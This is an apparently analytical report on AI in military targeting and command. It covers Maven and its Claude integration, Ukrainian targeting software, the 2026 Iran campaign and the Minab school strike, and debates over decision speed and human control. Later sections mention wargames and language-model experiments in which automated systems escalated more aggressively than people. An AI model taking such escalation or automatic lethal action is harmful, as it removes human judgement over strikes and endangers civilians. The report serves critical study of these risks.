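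*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains how Maven works, drawing on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven takes in radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data, and shows them together on a map. The user picks a target. Maven then identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike it and proposes a course of action, with a direction of attack and a munition. Stanley said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" to do this. By September he put the number at "six, eight, ten", according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

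The exact number of systems that Maven replaces matters less than the retyping it removes. At 90 seconds for each of the seven transfers between eight systems, a single tool saves ten and a half minutes. This saving does not require sophisticated AI, and it may be Maven's most dependable benefit.

Maven was linked to weapons in stages, according to a history by the defence writer Alex Hollings quoted in Delaporte (2026), *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator*. In a 2020 test, Maven sent its first firing order to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. In 2023, during combat operations in the Middle East, it created fire missions directly in the Army's artillery software. In June 2025 the Army connected it to the software that plans helicopter and other flights. Hollings also writes that Maven can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour and that its image recognition sorts what it detects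 into friendly forces, enemies and civilians. Neither of these stated capabilities comes with an error rate.

Large language models arrived in late 2024, when Palantir added Claude. Accounts differ on what Claude did. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a chosen kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance, and that after an attack it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts are closer than they seem, because an officer with a long list starts at the top, and whatever ranks the points of interest therefore has a large influence on which ones become targets.

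The number of Maven Smart System users doubled during the war with Iran, from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). By January the system had reached all the major American combatant commands and NATO's allied commands. In March Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered the department to make it a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year. Its contract ceiling had already risen above $1 billion in 2025.

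Compute has become one of the main limits on further growth. James Mazol, a senior research official, said at the conference Harper covered that the department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres. It wants Congress to pay for government-owned centres and for smaller units in containers for troops in the field.

Much less is public about Maven's accuracy. In March 2026 Air Force Times was still citing Bloomberg's figures from 2024, which showed Maven was much less accurate than human analysts. Those figures predate Maven's language models and most of its users, so the current system may do much better, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

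### Ukraine

Ukraine assembled its targeting chain from several programs, some of which volunteers started. Delta is a shared digital map that soldiers open on ordinary laptops, tablets and phones. Drone crews, observers and analysts mark enemy positions on it, and other units can see the marks almost at once. Artillery crews also use programs such as Kropyva, which calculates how to aim a gun, and GIS Arta, which offers each target to the guns best placed to hit it. Most of the automation is therefore in the compute layer, and a little is in modelling. A person usually still recognises the target, chooses the weapon and fires it.

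Press reports in 2022 credited GIS Arta with cutting the time from a target report to artillery fire from about 20 minutes to about one. The one-minute figure is probably a best case, like the 20 seconds at Yuma. The reports also partly credited the software for Ukraine's success in a battle on the Siverskyi Donets river that May, in which Ukrainian artillery wrecked dozens of Russian armoured vehicles at a pontoon crossing. Vehicles queuing for a bridge are among the easiest targets for artillery because they are close together and can't leave quickly. The battle is good evidence that Ukraine could find the crossing and direct artillery fire onto it, but weaker evidence that saving the last few minutes affected the outcome.

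More recently, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports testimony to Congress that AI in Ukraine has cut decision times from hours to minutes. This figure has no stated start or end point, so it can't be compared with the other times.

Jakub Jajcay's drone team took 15 minutes to carry out a strike after a request arrived, and occasionally had to wait another half hour for a radio frequency. If a shared map cut the time to pass on a detection from ten minutes to ten seconds, the whole chain would shrink from 25 minutes to about 15 when there was no wait. With the half-hour wait, it would shrink from 55 minutes to about 45, a saving of less than a fifth.

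The bottleneck in that team was thus the radio link, followed by the drones, which often failed or were lost to jamming. Others place the bottleneck in sensing. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Both accounts can be right, because the wait for a frequency begins only after a target has been detected. Faster decision software would not solve either problem.

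### Operation Epic Fury

The 2026 air and missile campaign against Iran, which the United States calls Epic Fury, is the largest known use of AI in targeting. The Pentagon has publicly acknowledged using AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said on 11 March that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data in seconds. Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

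CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. It is hard to tell how much of that increase is due to the software, because the number of targets a force can strike in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has brought, and the United States had time to prepare. It is also unclear whose strikes the total includes, since O'Connor attributes it to a joint American and Israeli attack, while CSIS attributes it to the United States.

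The origin of the targets is another reason for caution. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the United States has compiled lists of fixed sites in Iran over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. The opening strikes on the fixed sites would therefore have needed target-finding software least, though Maven could still have saved a great deal of time in matching weapons to those sites.

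The later pace also suggests that flying, loading, launching and human checks limited the campaign's speed more than proposing targets did. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or 14 an hour. If Maven really can propose 1,000 an hour, it could have listed them all in 13 hours.

A White House account of 8 April, which Klare summarises, lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets among the 13,000, leaving roughly 8,000 of other kinds. The White House said every one was a legitimate military target, while journalists documented destroyed civilian buildings. No public record shows how many of the targets came from software, how long anyone looked at each one, or how many were wrong.

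### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore cite Iranian state media reports that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

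By late November the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. Nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts agree on the main points. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound and had once been part of it. The New York Times reported on 11 March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the inquiry appeared to indicate an American strike. Cohen and two colleagues at CNN reported that US Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, had created the coordinates from old information.

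How the site stayed on the list is less certain. In Albergotti's account, which relies on former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, analysts had chosen the compound in advance, military lawyers would have reviewed it, and other reviewers would have checked it again in the last day or two before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but only someone comparing them with older images would have noticed the changes. Reviewers who saw anything odd could have asked for software to compare the images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

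Reports published in the summer made the human failures look worse. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the platform staff use to develop targets had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed an analyst's note that the site was a school, and that its intelligence databases were not properly linked.

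| Possible cause | Evidence | How far it is established |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Preliminary inquiry, described by officials to several news organisations | Best supported, though the Pentagon has published nothing |
| Failure of human checking | Three sources on the bypassed alerts; the missed note | Well supported, without official confirmation |
| Unlinked databases | Press account of technical failures | Plausible as a contributing cause |
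| An error by AI software | None made public; officials thought it unlikely | Not shown, and not ruled out |
| Too much reliance on AI | Press reports and analysts' warnings | Allegation |

Accounts conflict on the last two rows. O'Connor mentions reports that over-reliance on AI was partly to blame for the strike. Klare writes that, in Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision, yet he also calls AI's role unclear. Albergotti's sources blame people and an old, human-made list. These accounts could be compatible. Software may have built the first day's list from old entries, in which case people made the original error and software copied it into the new list. Only a log of how this target was handled would settle the question.

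Albergotti prematurely treated the suspicion of AI as disproved in March, before the investigators had reported. But the argument that more software could have prevented the strike is worth taking seriously. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, and some targeting experts want an automatic check of every target against public maps, with a person reviewing any mismatch. Such a check would have required few resources. However, the existing platform already issued warnings, and commanders overrode them. A new alert would help only if the target stayed off the list until somebody had dealt with the alert.

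Rechecking the sites would not have taken long either. If each check takes half an hour, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for 50 analysts. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, so they could have allowed time for this.

According to Michigan Public (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm. Their tasks included confirming that targets were military and listing sites that should not be struck, such as schools. The teams were meant to catch this kind of error, but it is unknown whether a full team would have caught this one.

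Feedback after the strike was also incomplete. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. Analysts finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. Central Command let only a handful of officers read the interviews with those involved, although other commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the lessons.

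A US official gave Cohen a different explanation, that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. Another of Cohen's sources said the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead together, and that senior leaders did not want a repeat of the agency's 2025 report on Fordo, after which its director lost his job. Either way, units still striking Iran went months without the full explanation of a known error.

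### What got measured

Armed forces publish speed and volume much more readily than accuracy.

| Case | Speed or volume | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2020 | 20 seconds from data to order | Several misfires, no rate |
| 18th Airborne Corps | About 20 staff matching more than 2,000 | No public figure |
| Ukraine | Hours to minutes for decisions | Hit rates for some drone teams |
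| Epic Fury, 2026 | 13,000 targets in 38 days | No public figure |

Times are reported partly because they can be measured the same day, while finding out what a bomb hit can take weeks, and in wartime the answer may be secret. But the people who publish the times usually also run the programme or sell the software, and they have little reason to wait for the strike results. A count of targets is also easy to mistake for progress, as happened with the truck counts in Laos.

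The effect on a war is even harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Events since the spring partly support him. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had struck most of the targets on their list, but the war went on. The software apparently did its task, which was to help strike targets, and it may even have shortened parts of the campaign. But the Iranian case shows that a force can work through a very long target list quickly without getting the result it wanted.

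Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, is more concerned with whether anyone checks the results. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistakes faster. If 1% of the entries in a target database are wrong, 100 strikes will hit about one wrong site and 13,000 will hit about 130. Software could also look for such entries, but Lewis says armed forces rarely ask suppliers for tools to prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.

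## How automation changes the pace and organisation of command

Faster targeting chains also change how command is organised. Commanders have less time to decide, more ranks can see the same map, and some staff jobs disappear. Soldiers and scholars disagree about whether the faster side wins, which rank should decide, and whether the resulting process is still a decision loop.

### Whether the faster side wins

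The argument for speed began with fighter pilots, each trying to act before the other could respond. Annett (2026) extends it to whole forces in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, arguing that a side that filters information and commits to a decision sooner can remove its opponent's options before the opponent has considered them. Annett, a researcher at the US National Defense University, expects differences in decision-making ability and speed to be decisive, but gives no example of a battle they decided.

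The Department of War (2026) adopted the principle that "speed wins" in its AI strategy of 9 January 2026. Most of the strategy concerns how fast the department learns and adopts new tools, rather than the pace of command. Hegseth, who signed it, told his staff to "weaponize learning speed". He wants feedback from users within days instead of years, and software updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. A board that meets monthly can waive any obstructive rule that is not set by law. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said "Speed wins; speed dominates" about measuring how quickly the department deploys AI.

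The claim that faster learning gives an advantage is easier to support than the same claim about faster decisions. Suppose an enemy changes its camouflage every 60 days, and each change defeats a detector until developers retrain it. If retraining takes 30 days, the detector works half the time. If it takes five days, the detector works 92% of the time. If it takes more than 60, the camouflage changes again before retraining is finished, so the detector never works. Both sides in Ukraine have gained and lost advantages in this way.

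Hegseth also writes in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", presumably meaning models that don't quite do what their users intend. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. But if developers update a detector in five days and never test it in snow, it may give wrong results there despite being up to date.

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), the strategic studies scholar James Johnson argues that machines can speed up observation but cannot supply orientation, which Boyd put at the centre of his loop. Software finds patterns in past data, but there is almost no data on nuclear war, and in any war the enemy tries to change the rules. A person can reason from a surprising fact to its most likely explanation and improvise. Johnson argues that speeding up a loop that lacks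 this ability only leads to the wrong action sooner.

Part of this is out of date because Johnson wrote before the current language models. An agent that compares a patrol's report with an intercepted message and looks for the reason they disagree is doing some of what he thought only people could do. People don't always supply good orientation either. In 1991, human planners wrongly assumed that Scud crews would take half an hour to leave. Johnson's point about data holds up better. A simulated nuclear crisis contains only the behaviour that its designers or its models put into it, so training on a million such simulations doesn't show how a real government would react.

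In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) doubts that the OODA loop is the right way to think about the problem. He points out that an opponent may not think in the same way or have the same information, so there may be no matching loop to outpace. He also argues that acting at the best moment can matter more than acting first.

Delaying a strike can allow a force to destroy more targets. Suppose a drone is following a launcher that has just fired, and an immediate strike has a 70% chance of destroying it. The drone could instead follow it to a hiding place that holds three more launchers, with a 60% chance of keeping it in view. If each strike there also has a 70% chance of success, waiting would destroy 1.7 launchers on average, compared with 0.7 for striking immediately. This comparison assumes that the force has four weapons and that the launcher doesn't fire again on the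 way.

Daniels's third doubt is about scale. A duel has two pilots with one loop each, while an army has thousands of people whose loops run at different speeds and depend on one another, and bad information can enter at each connection. Boyd recognised this, writing in a passage that Johnson quotes that higher levels of command have slower cycles and that the faster cycles below have to fit within them. Suppose a division reviews its aim every 12 hours and its companies act every ten minutes. Each company acts 72 times between reviews. If software lets the companies act every minute, each acts 720 times, so a wrong aim leads to ten times as many misdirected actions before anyone reviews it.

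Decision speed therefore matters most in situations that resemble a duel. A ship with 100 seconds to stop a missile gains a great deal from software that saves ten of them. There is much less evidence that speed helps in a campaign that lasts months, and the fact that striking 13,000 targets in Iran did not end the war is some evidence against it.

### Why cheaper prediction makes judgement more valuable

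Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into parts to explain what remains for people to do. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, while judgement means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Because decisions need both, the demand for judgement increases as automation makes prediction easier.

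A small calculation shows how the two fit together. Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a launcher and C the harm of destroying a civilian lorry by mistake. A strike is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If the harm is as large as the benefit, p has to be above 50%. If the harm is four times as large, p has to be above 80%, and if it is 19 times as large, above 95%. Better software improves the estimate of p, but a person still has to decide how large the benefit (B) and the harm (C) are, and both can change when a truck drives into a town or a ceasefire is a day away.

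Sometimes a commander can settle B and C in advance, and machines can then apply that one judgement thousands of times. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to concentrate decisions at the top. Where the values depend on local circumstances, each prediction needs a new judgement from somebody who knows those circumstances, which pushes decisions down. They sort military tasks accordingly:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
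|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Judgement difficult | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The strike on the school in Minab fits the top right cell, whether or not software was involved, because the rule was clear (the compound next door was a military target) but the data was out of date.

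Their evidence comes mostly from history. Engines automated movement and firepower, and digital sensors and networks later automated much of observation. Each time, armed forces needed more people elsewhere in the loop. For instance, precise weapons let a smaller force do the same damage, but choosing the targets required larger headquarters. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) add in a later article, *Prediction and Judgment*, that good data also becomes more valuable as prediction gets easier.

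The pattern may not continue. Language models can follow plain-English instructions about values, which might move some difficult judgements into the "easy to define" row. Even if judgement becomes more valuable, armed forces may not pay for more of it. Hegseth cut the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm by 90% while the Pentagon was expanding its use of AI.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected an enemy to respond by changing the problem, for example by spreading false information or presenting targets that are morally harder to strike. Wars would then drag on with ambiguous results. The war with Iran seems to fit this prediction so far, but one war is weak evidence, and a shortage of missiles and bunker-busting bombs partly explains the outcome.

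### Generals who direct squads, and squads that act alone

Under mission command, a superior gives subordinates an aim and lets them choose how to reach it. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed it in the 19th century largely because armies had become too spread out and too fast for one person to direct. Boyd compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's aim and the superior agrees to let the subordinate choose the method. If mission command arose because one person could not direct a dispersed army, a live map that shows a general every squad could remove the reason for it.

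Johnson calls the officer who gives in to this temptation a "tactical general". The opposite is the "strategic corporal", US Marine general Charles Krulak's term for a junior leader whose choices have political consequences. AI could produce either, because the software that shows a general what the corporal sees can also give the corporal the kind of analysis that only a headquarters used to have.

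There is some evidence that digital tools draw decisions up to senior commanders. Goldfarb and Lindsay note that for several decades senior leaders have been able to intervene in individual targeting decisions. The French Army has found that some centralising digital tools, together with bureaucracy, can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, called his own service "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse". His complaint predates most military AI, so some of the centralisation comes from an existing habit that software would make easier to indulge.

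The main evidence for a pull towards decentralisation comes from Ukraine. Raska cites commercial drones, modified by local companies, that identify and locate enemy positions on their own, even without satellite navigation. A small unit with such a drone can do its own reconnaissance. Observers inside and outside Ukraine also credited mission command with much of the Ukrainian army's success early in the war. Their claim is hard to check, because the Ukrainians were also defending their own country and the Russian attack had many other faults. Jamming is a firmer reason to expect decentralisation, because it can cut units off from the generals who would direct them.

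The tactical general also has limited time. Suppose a general can see 60 small units, and each has one question an hour that takes three minutes to answer. Answering them all would take three hours of work every hour. The general can direct a few units closely and neglect the rest, or answer everyone badly and risk the kind of overload that makes a headquarters collapse. Sending each question through the ranks is too slow for a launcher that leaves after six minutes. If four levels of command each take two minutes on the way up and two on the way down, the answer arrives after 16 minutes.

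The sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work Johnson draws on, concluded that there is no good way to organise a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Failures in a complex system are hard to foresee, so people on the spot need the freedom to deal with them. But when a system is tightly coupled, one failure quickly causes the next, and somebody at the centre has to coordinate a rapid response. Linking many automated sensors and weapons could well produce a system with both features, though software that slows or isolates parts of it would loosen the coupling.

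*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* proposes alternating between centralised and decentralised control. A headquarters might centralise control to launch a large operation, let small units take over as the fighting becomes confused, and centralise again for a decisive effort. This seems sensible for the flow of orders but harder for the people involved. Johnson warns that junior officers whom generals have always directed will lack experience when the link to headquarters fails, and they can't gain it at short notice. Armed forces could test for this fairly cheaply by cutting the link without notice during an exercise and recording what the junior officers do.

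Johnson illustrates why officers' independence matters with the case of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that an automated warning of incoming American missiles was false. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Johnson fears that officers used to carrying out instructions from above would be less likely to question such a warning.

### How many staff a headquarters needs

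The case for smaller headquarters rests mainly on exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps, in which about 20 people using Maven matched a much larger targeting cell. The January strategy goes beyond replacing staff within the existing process. Hegseth wants the department to rebuild each process as it would have been designed if current AI had existed at the time. He gave every service chief and combatant commander 30 days to appoint someone to lead this work. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

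Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to create more work for headquarters, because faster operations need more coordination, allies and agencies interpret the same data differently, and people have to maintain the software. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a headquarters has 200 people, of whom 150 collect data and match weapons to targets, while 50 judge the results. Software takes over 90% of the first group's work, leaving enough for 15 people and shrinking the headquarters to 65. But if the software also produces three times as many proposals, judging them as carefully as before takes 150 people. With another 15 engineers to maintain the software and 20 people to test it, the headquarters is back to 200.

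The commander could instead keep 50 people judging proposals and have them spend a third as long on each. The headquarters would then look more efficient when measured by staff or targets, and only a count of mistakes would show the effect of the shorter reviews. A fair test of a smaller staff would therefore count the engineers as staff, wherever they work, and compare how many targets were correct.

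Annett focuses more on people's roles in relation to the machine than on how many people there are. She wants authority to shift during an operation. People would approve individual actions when the risk of escalation is high, supervise and intervene when speed matters more, and shape the machine's aims and thresholds throughout. This would need staff who can do all three jobs and a clear rule about who changes the level of human control. Without that rule, two officers could each believe the other was approving the strikes.

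### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is also creating a headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead it. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands are the top-level headquarters that direct American forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a particular function. The new command would also have "service-like authorities", and Hegseth wants it to both buy equipment and use it.

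A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the team's leaders promised to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of December and to send President Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. They aim to have a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. Creating a combatant command requires Congress to change the law, but the leaders wrote that if it does not, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

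Under the plan, one headquarters would lead the mass production of drones, but Hegseth also promises to move decisions and money closer to front-line units so that they can adapt quickly. These aims can conflict. If the command orders 100,000 identical drones to get a low price and the enemy learns to jam their radio after the first 20,000 are built, front-line units will want a different radio while the factory still has 80,000 of the old design to build. The command could reduce the problem by standardising the connections between parts and letting units change the parts, much as Watling wants separate networks with common data standards.

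The command's effect on the chain of command in battle is less clear. Its approved mission includes delivering "persistent combat power" as well as building and sustaining drones. The published plans do not specify whether an autonomous unit deployed to the Middle East would take orders from US Central Command, as other forces there do, or from the new headquarters.

The plan also does not make the organisation smaller, because each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the Army had already ordered its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. These headquarters may speed up learning by giving drone work a budget and a career path, but they could also add people who must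 agree before a front-line unit can change anything.

### From OODA to predict-act

Sam White, deputy director of the US Army War College's Center for Strategic Leadership, argued on 9 November that automation is collapsing the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop into "predict-act" in three stages (White, 2026).

| Stage | What merges | Result | Some of White's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe and orient become "recognise" | Recognise, decide, act | The F-35 fighter's combined sensor picture; Maven |
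| 2 | Recognition becomes a forecast | Anticipate, decide, act | An AI-flown test aircraft that positions itself for a human opponent's next move |
| 3 | Anticipation and decision become "predict" | Predict, act | Automated missile defences; drones that guide themselves in the last part of an attack |

In the third stage, software forecasts what will happen and gives the forecast a confidence score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the system acts with no further human decision. A person sets the conditions under which the machine will act, but no longer decides whether to act in a particular case. White describes this as exchanging a self-correcting circle for a fast, one-way arrow. It also means acting on what will probably happen without understanding why.

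White's examples only partly support the image of an arrow. One of them is Phalanx, a ship-defence gun whose radar tracks both the incoming missile and the gun's own shells to correct the aim. This is still a closed loop, and a very fast one, but humans stopped deciding on each shot decades ago. The third stage is therefore real, but older and narrower than White's account of a current trajectory suggests.

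Readers commenting on the article objected that White had started from the wrong loop. His stages merge the steps of the simple circle, but in Boyd's own sketch orientation guides the other steps. One reader argued that a combined sensor picture is only better observation, and that a confidence score is "calcified history" because it reflects the data, labels and assumptions that developers chose months or years earlier. White also cites the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that experienced leaders recognise a pattern and respond without comparing options. The same reader pointed out that Klein's experts also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan could fail and build a story that explains the situation.

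The readers are right that Boyd's sketch of the OODA loop already allowed for action without a separate decision. But Boyd expected feedback to keep changing a person's orientation, while a threshold stays the same until someone changes it. White calls the question of whether predict-act is a new version of OODA or its replacement "academic", and the readers' objection doesn't undermine his practical warning.

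The threshold is the weakest part of such a system, even if the sensors work well. Suppose a hostile missile is 90 times as likely as a harmless object to set off an alarm. In open war, if half the unidentified objects are hostile, an alarm is right about 99% of the time. In a tense peace, if one object in a thousand is hostile, the same alarm is right only 8% of the time, but software that learned its confidence scores in the war would still report 99%. White advises commanders to demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and accept less in fast defensive fighting. This makes sense because a mistake does much more harm in a crisis, but raising the threshold from 90% to 98% would not stop these false alarms. Someone would also have to update the software's estimate of how many objects are hostile.

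White's other remedies include "circuit-breakers" that alert commanders to possible deception, and automatic responses that default to waiting or defending when the system is uncertain. Special teams would try to fool the force's own AI before an enemy does. Commanders would also hold surprise audits, in which staff rebuild by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan.

The audits are perhaps the best of these measures, because they would give staff practice and also produce evidence. If a staff can rebuild nine plans in ten, its commander knows that people still understand most of what the software proposes. An enemy who learns what trips the circuit-breakers could trip them deliberately just before an attack. Waiting is also a poor default for a ship that has 100 seconds to stop a missile, so each weapon would need its own setting.

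### Two automated sides

White most fears that two predict-act systems will trigger each other. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when, he writes, competing trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars from the American stock market in minutes. In his scenario, a faulty sensor or a planted signal leads one nuclear-armed state's software to predict an attack and strike first. The other side's software responds, and the two states are at war before any leader knows a crisis has begun.

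The analogy is useful but limited. American regulators traced the crash to a large automated sell order by one investment fund, which fast trading programs then amplified, so competition between algorithms was not the whole cause. A five-second pause in futures trading helped to stop the fall, most prices recovered within half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most absurd prices. War would be worse in that no exchange can pause both sides and nobody can undo a missile strike. It would also be slower, because missiles take minutes or hours to arrive while trades take a fraction of a second. White's scenario also needs software authorised to launch a pre-emptive attack, and none of the predict-act systems he lists as in service has that authority.

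A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of each side's rules for retaliation. Suppose side A answers every attack with one a times as large, and side B answers with one b times as large. After n full exchanges, the attacks are (a × b)ⁿ times their original size. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.1, they are about 16 times as large after ten exchanges. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.8, they shrink. Speed doesn't appear in the formula, so automation doesn't cause escalation just by making exchanges faster. But it does give leaders less time to change a or b. In the first example, they have ten days before the attacks grow 16-fold if each exchange takes a day, but only an hour and 40 minutes if each takes ten minutes.

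Automation also creates more chances for a conflict to start by accident. If each side's system has a one in 10,000 chance of a false trigger in any hour, the chance of at least one during a six-month crisis is about 35% for one side and 58% for both sides combined. White's default of restraint would help, because a side that waits after a small or doubtful attack sets its multiplier to zero.

Wargames offer limited evidence. Daniels cites a 2020 game by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that heavy use of AI and autonomous weapons could make a crisis less stable and cause unintended escalation. Decisions at machine speed made the crisis escalate sooner and weakened deterrence, and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. This last finding is the most worrying, because in the model it means that b stays high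 after A has lowered a. But a wargame shows how a crisis might go under its designers' assumptions, not how likely that is. The later experiments with language models, some of which chose more aggressively than human experts, are consistent with these findings but have the same limitation.

### A change of degree or of kind

Raska expects AI to "fundamentally reconceptualise" the logic of the decision loop over the next two decades, with machines doing the orienting and people only setting the mission and supervising. He adds that the idea "remains largely academic and theoretical". Goldfarb and Lindsay's history suggests a smaller change, in which machines take over one more part of the loop and people move to the others, as they have before.

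Armed forces could collect evidence to settle this, at least for a particular system.

| What to observe | Change of degree | Change of kind | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a person decides | During the event, only faster | Beforehand, about cases nobody has seen | Mostly the first; the second in missile defence and the last part of some drone flights |
| What happens if the software fails | Staff do the same work more slowly | Staff can no longer do it | Little published |
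| Whether staff can explain a plan | Yes, given time | No, even with time | None; White's audits would supply it |
| Levels of command | The same levels with fewer people | Some levels disappear | No level gone; new headquarters planned |

On this evidence, the change is mostly one of degree. Maven speeds up work that officers already did, and at Yuma a person still approved each recommendation. Where the decision is now made in advance, it covers short periods and few kinds of target.

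That boundary could shift without anyone announcing a new kind of warfare, so it helps to measure the time between the last human decision and the weapon's effect. That time is little more than a minute for the self-guiding drones in Ukraine, but could be several days under the pre-approved authorities the Pentagon expects AI to require.

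## What human approval still controls

A person can make the last decision before an attack at one of three points. A person "in the loop" approves each attack. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that will attack unless they stop it. The third point is before the loop starts, when a person sets conditions such as what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

| Place | What the person does | Nearest Pentagon category | With the standard launcher |
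|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | Semi-autonomous weapon | Looks at the truck, then orders the strike |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Has a few seconds to call off a drone that has picked the truck |
| Before the loop | Sets the targets, area and time limit | Autonomous weapon | Signs an order on Monday for any launcher in one valley until Friday |

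The categories in the first two rows follow the rough match in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A weapon can move between rows without a hardware change. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to decide on each attack.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using these labels because they depend on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if the loop is keeping a distance from the car in front. The labels also set no standard for the person's contribution, so an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on gets the same label as one who understands the evidence. The three places are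 still useful for asking when somebody decided, but the answer doesn't prove that the person decided well.

### Aegis and Patriot

For decades, air-defence crews have exercised control at three points: when they write the firing rules, when they approve a launch and when they stop an automatic one. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets a crew write rules in advance about an object's speed, height, range and heading. In its slower modes, an operator approves each launch. In its fastest mode, the system fires at anything that fits the rules unless somebody stops it.

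A supervisor's power to stop an attack shrinks quickly when several missiles arrive together. If eight appear at once, 100 seconds from impact, and the supervisor checks them one by one, each gets 12.5 seconds, and less in practice because the ship must fire well before impact. The Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, leaves even less time. A former operator quoted by DiNapoli said that pressing its authorisation button "starts to reach the limits of what humans can react to".

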